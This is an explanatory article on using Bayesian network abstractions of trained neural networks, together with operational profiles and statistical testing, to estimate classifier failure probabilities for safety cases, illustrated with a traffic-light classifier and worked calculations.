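# Bayesian network abstractions of neural networks in reliability assessment and safety cases

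## What must a safety case show about a neural network?

A Bayesian network abstraction of a neural network is a small probabilistic model that summarises how a much larger, trained network responds to a set of data. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues at the University of Liverpool and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) proposed it in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021). They hoped a smaller model would be easier to analyse, because existing ways of checking a neural network scale badly with the size of both the network and the dataset.

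In some industries, a developer must make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a product will fail rarely enough. When the product contains a neural network, most of the available tests and proofs concern particular inputs, but the safety case must cover all the inputs the product will receive in use. A Bayesian network abstraction of the neural network might help developers argue from the particular inputs to all of them. This is still a proposal, and no industry has an established practice of building safety cases this way.

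### A traffic-light classifier

A camera component in a self-driving car might receive a photograph of a traffic light and label it red, amber or green. It does this with a neural network, which is a sequence of layers of simple computing units called neurons. The first layer holds the pixel values. A neuron in a later layer multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a fixed number (a weight), adds the products together and adds a constant (the bias). An activation function then converts this sum into the neuron's activation. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero.

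Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 1.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.1. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the activation is 0.7. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.6 give −0.8, so the activation is 0. The last layer produces one number for each label, scaled so that the numbers add up to 1, perhaps 0.90 for red, 0.07 for amber and 0.03 for green. The component returns the label with the largest number. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

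A training algorithm adjusts the weights and biases until the network's labels mostly match those that people gave to a collection of photographs. In Berthier and colleagues' experiments, even a toy network that classifies handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, with about 98% accuracy on validation data, has 227,688 weights and biases. No engineer chose any of these values to meet a requirement, whereas in ordinary software a reviewer can often trace a requirement to the code that implements it. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a training dataset only partly makes up for the loss of this traceability, since it is at best an incomplete description of the problem.

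### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. European safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

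One common way to write a safety case down is the claims, arguments and evidence notation. A claim is a statement about the system or some part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as the log of a test. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. On paper the whole thing is a tree, with the top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves. (Zhao and colleagues use the main rival, goal structuring notation, in which goals, strategies and solutions do much the same work.)

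The tree is needed because top claims are vague. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, gives the example "the system is adequately safe", which no piece of evidence can directly support or refute. An earlier analysis of real safety cases had identified five kinds of argument step, called blocks, that together break such claims down. For the traffic-light component, the blocks might look like this.

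- Concretion gives a claim a more precise definition. "The component reads traffic lights reliably" becomes "the probability that it misreads the next light is below one in 10,000". The threshold would come from an analysis of the whole car.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for instance one claim for daylight, one for night and one for low sun.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. The engineers tested a copy of the network in a laboratory, and the case needs a conclusion about the copy in the car.
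- Calculation, or proof, derives a value. Given an error rate for each lighting condition, arithmetic yields the overall rate.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to the claim that it directly supports, such as a test log to a claim about the number of errors in that test.

Each step may also need a side claim to justify it. The substitution above holds only if the laboratory copy and the installed copy behave alike, with the same weights, the same camera and the same numerical precision. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their outlines to save space, but warn that a real case would have to state and justify them.

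Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same notation to arguments that an AI model cannot assist cyber attacks, sorts defeaters by what they target. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as a record of misread lights on one street would. An undermining defeater discredits the evidence, as mistakes in labelling the test photographs would. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, photographs all taken in July may be accurate but give little support to a claim about January.

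### Failure probability and the operational profile

For a classifier, the precise claim usually concerns its failure probability, written λ. This is the probability that the network will misclassify the next input. The phrase "next input" has a definite meaning only once somebody has said which inputs occur and how often, and that is the job of the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the component will meet in use. Dong and colleagues define the failure probability as

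λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x ranges over all possible inputs, I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile's density at x. If the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes a sum. Zhao and colleagues use the sum and equate it with the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the safety standard IEC 61508 that suits equipment that acts only when needed, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system.

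The integral for failure probability includes Op(x), so the same network can have a different failure probability in each place it is used. In the invented figures below, the traffic-light network has a fixed error rate in each of three conditions, and the mix of conditions differs between two vehicles and a test set.

| Condition | Errors per 1,000 images | Daytime shuttle | Evening delivery van | Balanced test set |
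|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 | 90% | 40% | one third |
| Night | 5 | 9% | 45% | one third |
| Low sun behind the light | 40 | 1% | 15% | one third |
| Overall error rate | | 0.00175 | 0.00865 | 0.0153 |

For the shuttle, λ is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.040 = 0.00175. The van carries the same network with the same weights, but its failure probability is about five times as high. Over 1,000 independent images, the shuttle has a 17% chance of making no errors, and the van has a chance of about 0.02%. The test set matches neither vehicle's mix of conditions. Dong and colleagues observe that developers normally collect balanced training data, because they want good performance on every category of input and may not yet know the profile. The error rate on a balanced set estimates λ only for a vehicle that meets the conditions in equal shares.

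The example also assumes that both vehicles have the same error rate at night. Camera images taken at night in a lit city centre differ from those taken on a country road, so a real assessor would need evidence for that assumption or a finer division of the conditions.

The definition counts every error alike, while Dong and colleagues distinguish safety-critical errors, such as labelling a red light green, from errors that only harm performance. An assessor can restrict I(x) to safety-critical errors and get a smaller λ that bears more directly on safety. The definition also treats successive inputs as independent draws from the profile. Consecutive video frames of the same light are not independent, so someone has to decide whether "one input" means a frame or a whole approach to a junction.

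Nobody knows λ exactly, so a usable claim in the safety case needs both a bound on λ and a degree of confidence in that bound. Zhao and colleagues separate the uncertainty in the world, which λ measures, from the assessor's uncertainty about whether a statement such as "λ is below one in 10,000" is true.

### Why evidence about single images falls short

Much of the research on checking neural networks concerns a different property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if every other image within a small distance of it gets the same label. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.02 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.02 at the same time. An image within the radius that gets a different label is an adversarial example.

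Such examples are easy enough to find for traffic lights. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports that changing one pixel in a dashboard photograph could make a classifier label a red light as green. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023), a doctoral thesis that extends the Liverpool technique, reproduces a perturbed image of a traffic light that a network labelled as a lipstick.

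For a given image, the 2018 work computes two bounds, a radius inside which no adversarial example exists and a larger radius at which the search has found one. The inner bound is strong evidence about that image because it covers more variations than any test could, but it supports very little of the claim about λ.

Local robustness means that a network gives nearby inputs the same label, but that label may be wrong. Dong and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels every input "dog". It is perfectly robust and useless, as would be a traffic-light component that always outputs "green". Robustness checks provide evidence about reliability only when they compare the network's label with the true one.

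The neighbourhoods are also small. Rain on the lens, or a shift of the camera by a few centimetres, changes many pixels by far more than 0.02. Dong and colleagues cite a study of real image datasets in which images of different classes lay at least 2*r* apart, with *r* normally three to seven times the radius used in robustness research. So proofs of robustness around a red light and around the nearest green one together cover at most about a third of the straight line between them. Filling the remaining space with more neighbourhoods is infeasible for images, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The computation needed to check even one neighbourhood exactly also grows exponentially, according to *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

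Averaging over many test images does not solve this problem. A result such as "98% of the images in the dataset have robust neighbourhoods" gives each image equal weight and leaves out the operational profile.

Evidence about neurons has a similar weakness. Testers might report that the test images activated 95% of the neurons in the traffic-light network. Berthier and colleagues object that a single neuron has no clear meaning, so it is hard to say what failing to activate the other 5% would mean for a driver.

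The safety case has to connect evidence about single inputs or single neurons to a claim about all inputs in use, weighted by how often they occur. Zhao and colleagues judge that results such as local robustness are not enough by themselves to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system. Berthier and colleagues leave for further investigation whether low-level evidence can support a claim such as freedom from failure over the next *k* uses.

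An intermediate model might help if it grouped inputs that the network treats alike and recorded how common each group is. The Bayesian abstraction is a candidate. Each of its nodes stands for a hidden feature, a number computed from all the activations of one layer. Berthier and colleagues built it to explain a network's behaviour, monitor the network in use and guide testing, but they did not propose using it to estimate λ. Reasoning about the abstraction in place of the network would be a substitution step in the safety case. This step would need separate evidence for its side claim that the abstraction follows the network closely enough for the purpose.

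### Bayesian networks, and other things called Bayesian

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, and a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow runs from a parent to a child whose probabilities depend on it. A variable without parents has a table of its probabilities, and every other variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. Once its parents' values are fixed, a variable is assumed to be independent of all others except those further down the arrows from it. This assumption keeps the tables small. Ten two-valued variables have 1,024 joint combinations, but if no variable has more than two parents, at most 40 numbers determine the probabilities of all the combinations.

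Suppose the abstraction of the traffic-light network had only two nodes. The parent is a hidden feature that happens to rise with the glow at the top of the lamp housing. Its values are divided into two feature intervals, low and high. The child is the network's label. In the dataset, 40% of images fall in the high interval. The network labels 95% of those images red, compared with 2% of the images in the low interval.

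Working along the arrow means multiplying and adding, so the overall probability of the label red is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.392. Working against the arrow means dividing, so the share of red-labelled images in the high interval is 0.38 / 0.392, or about 97%. The other 3% are images that the network labelled red without much glow at the top, and an engineer might well want to look at those first. This calculation doesn't use the lamp's true colour. The two tables describe what the network does, and estimating its errors would also require correctly labelled images.

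The Bayesian abstraction leaves the original network's weights fixed, and its probabilities reflect the variety of the inputs. It can be confused with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the spread of the answers across plausible weights indicates how far to trust a prediction. Both differ from Bayesian inference about λ, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure probability and updates it with test results, without needing a network diagram.

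Safety engineers have long used Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, for another purpose. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes one built with experts who had assessed safety-critical software for safety authorities. An independent assessor in that field has to weigh specification documents, the manufacturer's record, commercial pressures and much else before recommending whether to license a system. The model covered an early part of that task, and its goal node was the adequacy of the computer system specification. Both the diagram and the numbers in its tables came from discussion with the experts, and its builders called it work in progress.

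The nuclear model and the Bayesian abstraction are both Bayesian networks, with arrows and conditional probability tables. The probabilities in the nuclear model express an assessor's judgement about documents and the people who wrote them, while those in the abstraction are frequencies, obtained by running a dataset through a trained neural network and counting which feature intervals occur together.

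## How is a trained network turned into a Bayesian network?

Counting feature intervals is the last step of the construction. An engineer first has to decide which layers to summarise, how to reduce each layer to a few hidden features, and where to cut each feature into intervals. Berthier and colleagues left these choices open, and their software offers several options for each.

The idea came out of a wider effort to adapt software testing to neural networks. Liverpool and several other UK universities began that effort in the summer of 2018 with support from Dstl, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021). *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early product, a program called DeepConcolic that generates new test images to activate neurons that existing tests left inactive.

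Berthier and colleagues use learned features instead of neurons, which they consider the smallest meaningful units. Other researchers had already replaced networks with simpler objects, such as a record of which neurons in a layer are active, or boxes enclosing the neurons' values. Ashmore and Hill's *Boxing Clever* (2018) describes how to divide the input space into boxes and find the empty ones. The Bayesian abstraction adds probabilities and links from each layer to the next.

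### From a layer to a few features

To build the Bayesian network, the engineer first runs the training images through the trained neural network and records the value of every neuron in the chosen layers.

In Berthier and colleagues' small digit classifier, an image of 784 pixels enters a convolutional layer with eight filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces one value at each of 26 × 26 positions, so the layer produces 5,408 values per image. A dense layer, in which every neuron receives all of these values, reduces them to 42, and the last layer produces 10 numbers, one for each digit. An abstraction with two features per layer replaces the three layers' 5,460 values with six.

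The formal definition uses each neuron's weighted sum before the activation function. The tutorial instead describes recording the neurons' outputs, and DeepConcolic accepts several kinds of layer, including separate ReLU layers. The difference can matter because ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, however far below zero it was.

An abstraction can also skip layers, as Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022) did in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*. For two image classifiers with more than 15 layers each, Alshareef chose three layers: two directly after blocks of convolutions and one dense layer shortly before the output. Alshareef's reason, given in the thesis, was a belief that these layers capture patterns relevant to the network's decisions.

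A hidden feature is a weighted sum of a layer's values:

f = w₁(a₁ − μ₁) + w₂(a₂ − μ₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − μₙ)

Here aₖ is the value of neuron k for one image, and μₖ is that neuron's average value over the training images. The weights w define the feature and are separate from the neural network's own weights.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one way to choose them. It picks the weights that make f vary most from image to image, given that their squares must add up to 1. Each further feature varies as much as possible while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. The weights are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together, and the eigenvalues are the variances of the features. Neurons with large values can dominate this calculation, so in one example Alshareef first rescales every neuron to a standard deviation of 1. Berthier and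 colleagues' software allows PCA with or without this rescaling.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is designed to find features that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. PCA guarantees only the weaker property that features are uncorrelated. An ICA program first transforms the values so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then searches for combinations whose distributions look least like a bell curve. Mixtures of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so a combination far from one has probably isolated a single quantity. Unlike PCA features, ICA features need not be at right angles and are not ranked.

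Both methods are linear. Berthier and colleagues used only linear features because they also wanted to generate test images whose feature value falls in a chosen interval, and a linear feature let them write that condition as two linear inequalities. Alshareef also used kernel PCA, which is non-linear.

PCA and ICA use neither the labels nor the network's decision. In the traffic-light network, the largest variation in a layer might come from the brightness of the sky, while the difference between amber and red could be much smaller and fall in a component that the engineer discards. The tutorial explicitly assumes that each extracted dimension captures a feature the network has learned, and Alshareef acknowledges that the basic construction does not relate the features to the decision.

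### Dividing the features into intervals

Hidden features are continuous, but a probability table needs a finite number of entries, so the engineer divides each feature's range into intervals, again using the training images.

The simplest option is to divide the range between the smallest and largest training values into intervals of equal width. This is easy to explain, but a few extreme images can stretch the range and leave most of the data in one interval. Intervals of equal population avoid this because each holds about the same number of training images, which makes them narrower where the data are dense.

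A density-based division sets boundaries according to how common each value is in the training data. A program estimates this by placing a small bell curve on every training value and adding the curves together. It puts a boundary wherever the resulting curve crosses a chosen minimum height, and another at each prominent dip above that height. If a feature has one hump for lit red lamps and another for unlit ones, the boundary falls in the dip between them, whereas an equal-width boundary might cut through a hump.

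Equal-width and equal-population intervals cover only the range of the training data. The engineer can add two outer intervals that contain no training images, one below the smallest training value and one above the largest. Berthier and colleagues assume that these regions correspond to corner cases, unusual conditions in which the network may behave in untested ways. The software offers outer intervals as an option and defaults to two features per layer and two intervals per feature.

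These strategies all ignore the labels. Berthier and colleagues expect the choice of strategy to strongly affect whether the intervals separate inputs that really differ, and they suspect the best choice depends on a layer's function and depth.

### Drawing the arrows and filling the tables

Each feature becomes a node. Every feature in a chosen layer has an arrow to every feature in the next chosen layer, and there are no arrows between features in the same layer. With three features in each of three layers, the Bayesian network has nine nodes and 18 arrows.

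The diagram determines how to calculate the probability of a complete set of intervals, one for each feature:

P(F₁, F₂, …, F_K) = ∏ⱼ P(f₁ⱼ) × ∏ᵢ₌₂…K ∏ⱼ P(fᵢⱼ | Fᵢ₋₁)

Fᵢ is the combination of intervals for all features of layer i, fᵢⱼ is the interval of its j-th feature, and K is the number of chosen layers. Features of the first chosen layer have no parents, so they contribute unconditional probabilities, while the other features contribute entries from their conditional probability tables.

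The probabilities are needed because the summary discards most of the information in the neurons' values. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so if the engineer kept every neuron's value, each layer would completely determine the next and every conditional probability would be 0 or 1. In the summary, many different images share the same few intervals, and the probabilities measure how often the network sends such images to each interval in the next layer, which may differ from image to image.

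The lost information also makes the diagram's independence assumptions less justified. In the neural network, once all the values in one layer are known, earlier layers add no information about later ones. Two or three features of that layer may not retain enough information for this to hold, so a feature from an earlier layer could still help to predict a later one, and the Bayesian network has no arrow for that dependence. The Bayesian network also treats features of the first chosen layer as independent of each other, although PCA only makes them uncorrelated.

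A program fills the tables by counting. Alshareef gives the formulas explicitly. In plain notation, with N for a number of images, the conditional probability of interval k for a parent combination c is:

P(fᵢⱼ = k | Fᵢ₋₁ = c) = N(fᵢⱼ = k and Fᵢ₋₁ = c) / N(Fᵢ₋₁ = c)

For a feature without parents, the program divides the number of images whose feature value falls in the interval by the total. Berthier and colleagues call this step Bayesian inference, but the formulas include no prior belief and give ordinary frequencies.

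An engineer can keep the nodes and interval boundaries derived from the training images and refill the probability tables using a test set or images collected in use. The resulting probabilities describe the images used to fill the tables, so they match the operational profile only if those images came from it.

### A small example by hand

Suppose a chosen layer of the traffic-light network has three neurons, and an engineer has recorded their values for eight photographs. All the figures are invented. Neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together, and neuron 3 varies separately.

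| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C (next layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −1.0, low | 0.2, high | low |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.0, low | 0.0, high | low |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5, low | 0.0, high | low |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.5, low | 0.2, high | high |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0, high | 0.6, high | high |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0, high | 0.4, high | high |
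| 7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5, high | −0.8, low | high |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5, high | −0.6, low | low |

The neurons' averages are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. PCA on these values gives

A = 0.6 × (neuron 1 − 0.6) + 0.8 × (neuron 2 − 0.8)

B = neuron 3 − 0.9

For photograph 5, A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.0, and B is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Feature A accounts for about 76% of the total variance and B for the rest. Three numbers can be reduced to two without any loss in this example because neurons 1 and 2 move in exact proportion. In real layers, the reduction usually loses some information.

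The engineer splits each feature's range into two intervals of equal width. A ranges from −1.0 to 1.0, so its boundary is 0. B ranges from −0.8 to 0.6, so its boundary is −0.1. The last column shows the interval of feature C, which the engineer extracted from the next chosen layer in the same way. A and B are the parents of C, and the engineer completes C's table by counting the photographs.

| A | B | Photographs | Probability that C is low | Probability that C is high |
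|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| low | high | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| high | low | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| high | high | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Four photographs have A low and B high, and C is high in one of them, so the entry is 1/4. For A low and B low, the formula gives 0/0 because no photograph has that combination.

### Combinations that never occurred

The Bayesian network assigns a probability even to a row of C's table that no photograph reached. A is low in half of the photographs and B is low in a quarter. There is no arrow between A and B, so the network calculates the probability that both are low as 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. No photograph has this combination, so C's table has no numbers for it. Depending on how the engineer fills the row, the network's probability that C is high is between 0.53 and 0.66, compared with 0.5 in the photographs.

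The interval boundaries caused this problem. If each interval holds the same number of photographs, the boundary for B moves to 0.1 and each of the four parent combinations contains two photographs. C's table then has no empty rows, and the calculated probability that C is high is 0.5. Real data won't be this neat, but the choice of intervals can change the answers a lot.

Berthier and colleagues give no rule for filling an empty row. One option is to give every interval of the child the same probability, which amounts to a guess. Another is smoothing, a standard technique that adds a small constant to every count. An engineer can also merge intervals until every row has data, but this makes the summary coarser.

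A zero in an occupied row instead means that no photograph in that row had the given value. For example, two photographs had A high and B high, and neither had C low. Berthier and colleagues treat such a zero as a missing training example and suggest tracing it back to the input layer to identify a region of images that the training set lacks. But two photographs are weak evidence that the combination is impossible. If the true probability that C is low were 30%, there would still be a 49% chance that neither photograph had C low.

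A single zero entry makes the probability of a whole set of intervals zero, because the formula multiplies the entries together. An image used to fill the tables never gets probability zero, because it added to every count that applies to it. Berthier and colleagues flag any other image with probability zero as an outlier. Smoothing would remove the zeros, so an engineer who used it would have to choose a threshold for outliers instead.

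### How fast the tables grow

The example has only two parents with two intervals each. In general, if a node has *q* parent features and every feature has *m* intervals, there are m^q combinations of parent intervals. Its table has a probability for each of the node's own *m* intervals in each combination, for a total of m^(q+1) entries.

The tutorial uses Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in the same format as the handwritten digits. The last column below shows how many training images each parent combination would get if they were divided equally.

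| Parent features | Intervals per feature | Parent combinations | Table entries for one node | Images per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 625 | 480 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 | 19 |
| 10 | 5 | 9,765,625 | 48,828,125 | 0.006 |

With ten parents, 60,000 images could cover only 0.6% of the rows, even if every image had a different combination. The probabilities in the other 99.4% would have to be defaults or guesses. The averages also overstate how well the data cover the table, because some combinations are much more common than others. Even a node with three parents and five intervals could therefore have empty rows.

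Outer intervals add more rows to the probability tables. If each parent has two outer intervals as well as five ordinary ones, a node with three parents has 343 rows in its table instead of 125. If the engineer fills the table from the training images, at least 218 of those rows will be empty, because each includes a parent interval that contains no training images.

For this reason, Alshareef extracted only three features per layer, which kept the tables small enough to use five or ten intervals. An abstraction of three layers then has 3,765 table entries with five intervals and 60,030 with ten. The smaller of the two neural networks in those experiments has 312,202 trainable parameters, about 83 times the first figure and 5 times the second. Berthier and colleagues claim better scalability only if the numbers of features and intervals stay small. Keeping more of the network's information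 in the abstraction requires more features, and each added feature multiplies the size of the tables in the next layer by *m*.

### Queries in both directions

Once the tables are complete, an engineer can fix the interval of one feature and calculate the probabilities of the others. Berthier and colleagues call queries that follow the arrows causal reasoning and those that go against them evidential reasoning.

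With the equal-width table above, a forward query might be how likely C is to be high when A is high. B is high with probability 0.75 and low with probability 0.25, so the answer is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. In the photographs, the figure is three out of four, or 0.75. The Bayesian network overestimates it because it treats B as independent of A, but B is high in only half of the photographs with A high.

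The corresponding backward query is how likely A is to be high when C is high. The probability that both are high is 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375, which the engineer divides by the overall probability that C is high. The missing row affects that overall probability, so the answer could be anywhere from 67% to 82%. The row did not affect the forward query, which involved only cases with A high. With intervals of equal population, both queries give 75%, which matches the photographs.

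Berthier and colleagues also propose queries about labels. An engineer could fix a feature in the first layer and find the most probable label, or fix the label and see which early features become more likely. These queries need nodes that represent the labels. Their six-node example for the digit classifier summarises the ten outputs of the last layer as two features, so it has no node for "the digit is a 7". Alshareef later added a node for the label so that the Bayesian network could make its own predictions.

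### What "causal" means here

The tutorial's causality assumption is that the outputs of one layer depend on the outputs of a preceding layer. This is true by design for whole layers, because the network computes each layer from the one before. An arrow between two hidden features means only that the two may be dependent, and the table measures that dependence in a particular dataset.

Two features can be correlated without one influencing the other. Suppose that in the traffic-light photographs a bright lamp housing usually appears against a dark sky. The layer responds to both, but the engineer extracts only the feature for the housing. A later feature that the network computes entirely from the sky will still show a strong statistical dependence on the housing. In photographs taken against a bright sky, the correlation would no longer hold, and the numbers in the table would be wrong.

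In one experiment, Alshareef moved the recorded value of one feature to a neighbouring interval, refilled the tables and measured how much each had changed. Shifting a second-layer feature changed the tables of both third-layer features, by mean squared differences of about 0.011 and 0.008. Shifting a first-layer feature left the third-layer tables exactly as they were. Alshareef attributes this to the layered structure of the original network, in which each layer influences only the next. But the program fills the third-layer tables using only counts from the second and third layers, so a change to the first-layer records cannot affect them, whatever the network does. In the neural network itself, a change to the first layer's values would normally carry through to every later layer, so the experiment does not test cause and effect in that network.

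To test whether one feature causally affects a later one, an engineer would have to change the values inside the neural network, for instance by shifting a layer's values along the first feature's direction, and then run the remaining layers to see whether the later feature changed. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It combines ablation, which means disabling parts of a network, with a probability distribution over the network's units to infer how much each unit contributes to performance on a task.

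## How is a classifier's failure probability estimated and bounded?

To estimate or bound the failure probability λ, an assessor needs inputs with known true labels, which a Bayesian abstraction does not supply. The assessor also needs a reliability assessment model, a statistical procedure that calculates the estimate or bound from test evidence and an operational profile. Such models already exist and work without an abstraction.

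### Testing on inputs from the operational profile

The most direct method is to draw inputs at random from the operational profile, have people label them and count the network's errors. If the tests are independent, a network with failure probability λ has a chance of (1 − λ)^n of passing n tests without an error. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − λ)^n = 0.05, which gives λ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

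The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a bound of one in 10,000 for the traffic-light component, the assessor needs it to classify about 30,000 labelled photographs without error. One error raises the number of photographs needed to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000.

The 95% is a property of the test. A component whose failure probability exceeds one in 10,000 has less than a 5% chance of passing. But a good component can easily fail the test. A component with a failure probability of one in 20,000, half the permitted value, has only a 22% chance of classifying 30,000 photographs without an error.

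Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that ordinary accuracy testing gives an estimate of this kind, so a claim of high reliability needs a very large test set. The network also has to stay fixed, since test results from the old network don't directly apply to a retrained one.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Labelled photographs are expensive, so Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each one. A photograph of a red light still shows a red light after tiny changes to its pixels, so a program can generate thousands of variations whose true label is already known. Their model, which extends the one in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, measures how often the network misclassifies such variations and weights the result by how common the inputs are in use.

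The model divides the input space into m small cells and writes the failure probability as a sum:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The calculation is the same as the one for the shuttle and the delivery van, with cells in place of lighting conditions. Dong and colleagues demonstrate it on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a unit square and can stand for a red or green light.

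The cells should be small enough that every input in a cell has the same true label. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs with different true labels are always at least some minimum distance apart, a property called r-separation. They estimated this distance as 0.004013 from the closest differently labelled points in the data. They then divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so if the estimate is right, no cell contains inputs with different true labels.

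Unless some points are mislabelled, an estimate made this way can be too large but not too small, because new data may include a closer pair of points but cannot change the distance between existing ones. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimate as labelled data become available while the classifier is in use, and redrawing the cells if the estimate changes much.

To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, a program estimates the density of the data by adding up bell curves, as in the density-based division of hidden features, and multiplies the density at the centre of each cell by the cell's area. The data need no labels, so an operator can use raw recordings, but they must represent the operational profile, which balanced training data usually do not. In the Siemens example, the width setting for the bell curves was 0.2, or fifty times the side of a cell, so the estimated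 profile can't show much detail at the scale of single cells. To measure the uncertainty, the program repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data and records how much it varies.

To estimate the error rate in a cell that contains labelled data, the program takes the data's label as the true label for the whole cell. It then draws random points from the cell, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within it, and calculates the share that the network misclassifies. If a cell contains data with different labels despite the separation assumption, the program sets the cell's error rate to 1, the most pessimistic value.

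Many cells contain no data. For these, the program runs the network on random points in the cell and takes the most common label as the true one. Dong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If there are two labels and the network is wrong on 90% of an empty cell, that assumption fails, the wrong label is taken as true, and the estimated error rate is 10%. With more than two labels, the method can fail even when the assumption holds. A network that is right 20% of the time beats random guessing among ten labels, but it may give one particular wrong label 60% of the time, and that label is then taken as true. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such failure regions exist, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

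**Combining the cells.** The estimate of λ is the sum of the estimated products. If all the estimates are independent, its variance is

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] )

where E is the mean of an estimate and V its variance. Suppose a cell has a probability of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an error rate of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02. It contributes 0.004 to λ and 0.0000042 to the variance. Nearly all of that variance comes from the middle term, so more tests inside the cell would help much more than a better estimate of the profile. An upper bound on λ with 97.5% confidence is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the square root of V[λ].

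Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify. All the Opᵢ come from one dataset, and each bell curve covers many cells, so the estimates for neighbouring cells tend to be too high or too low together. If the network's errors also cluster in neighbouring cells, the formula understates the variance.

### Results on synthetic data

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens points and to two other synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The third column below gives the unweighted average of the cells' error rates.

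| Dataset | Error on test set | Average over cells | Estimated λ | Published 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

The operational profile affects the estimate most for the Siemens points. The network's errors cluster near the class boundary, where inputs are also most common, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate from about 0.0030 to 0.0049. The 62,500 cells take about 42 minutes at 0.04 seconds each.

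The published bounds don't follow from the published variances. For the Siemens points, the variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088. Multiplying 1.96 by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives the published bound of 0.004899, and the other two rows show the same pattern. Either the figures listed as variances are standard deviations, or the correct bounds are considerably higher, about 0.016 for the sparse data and 0.008 for the dense data.

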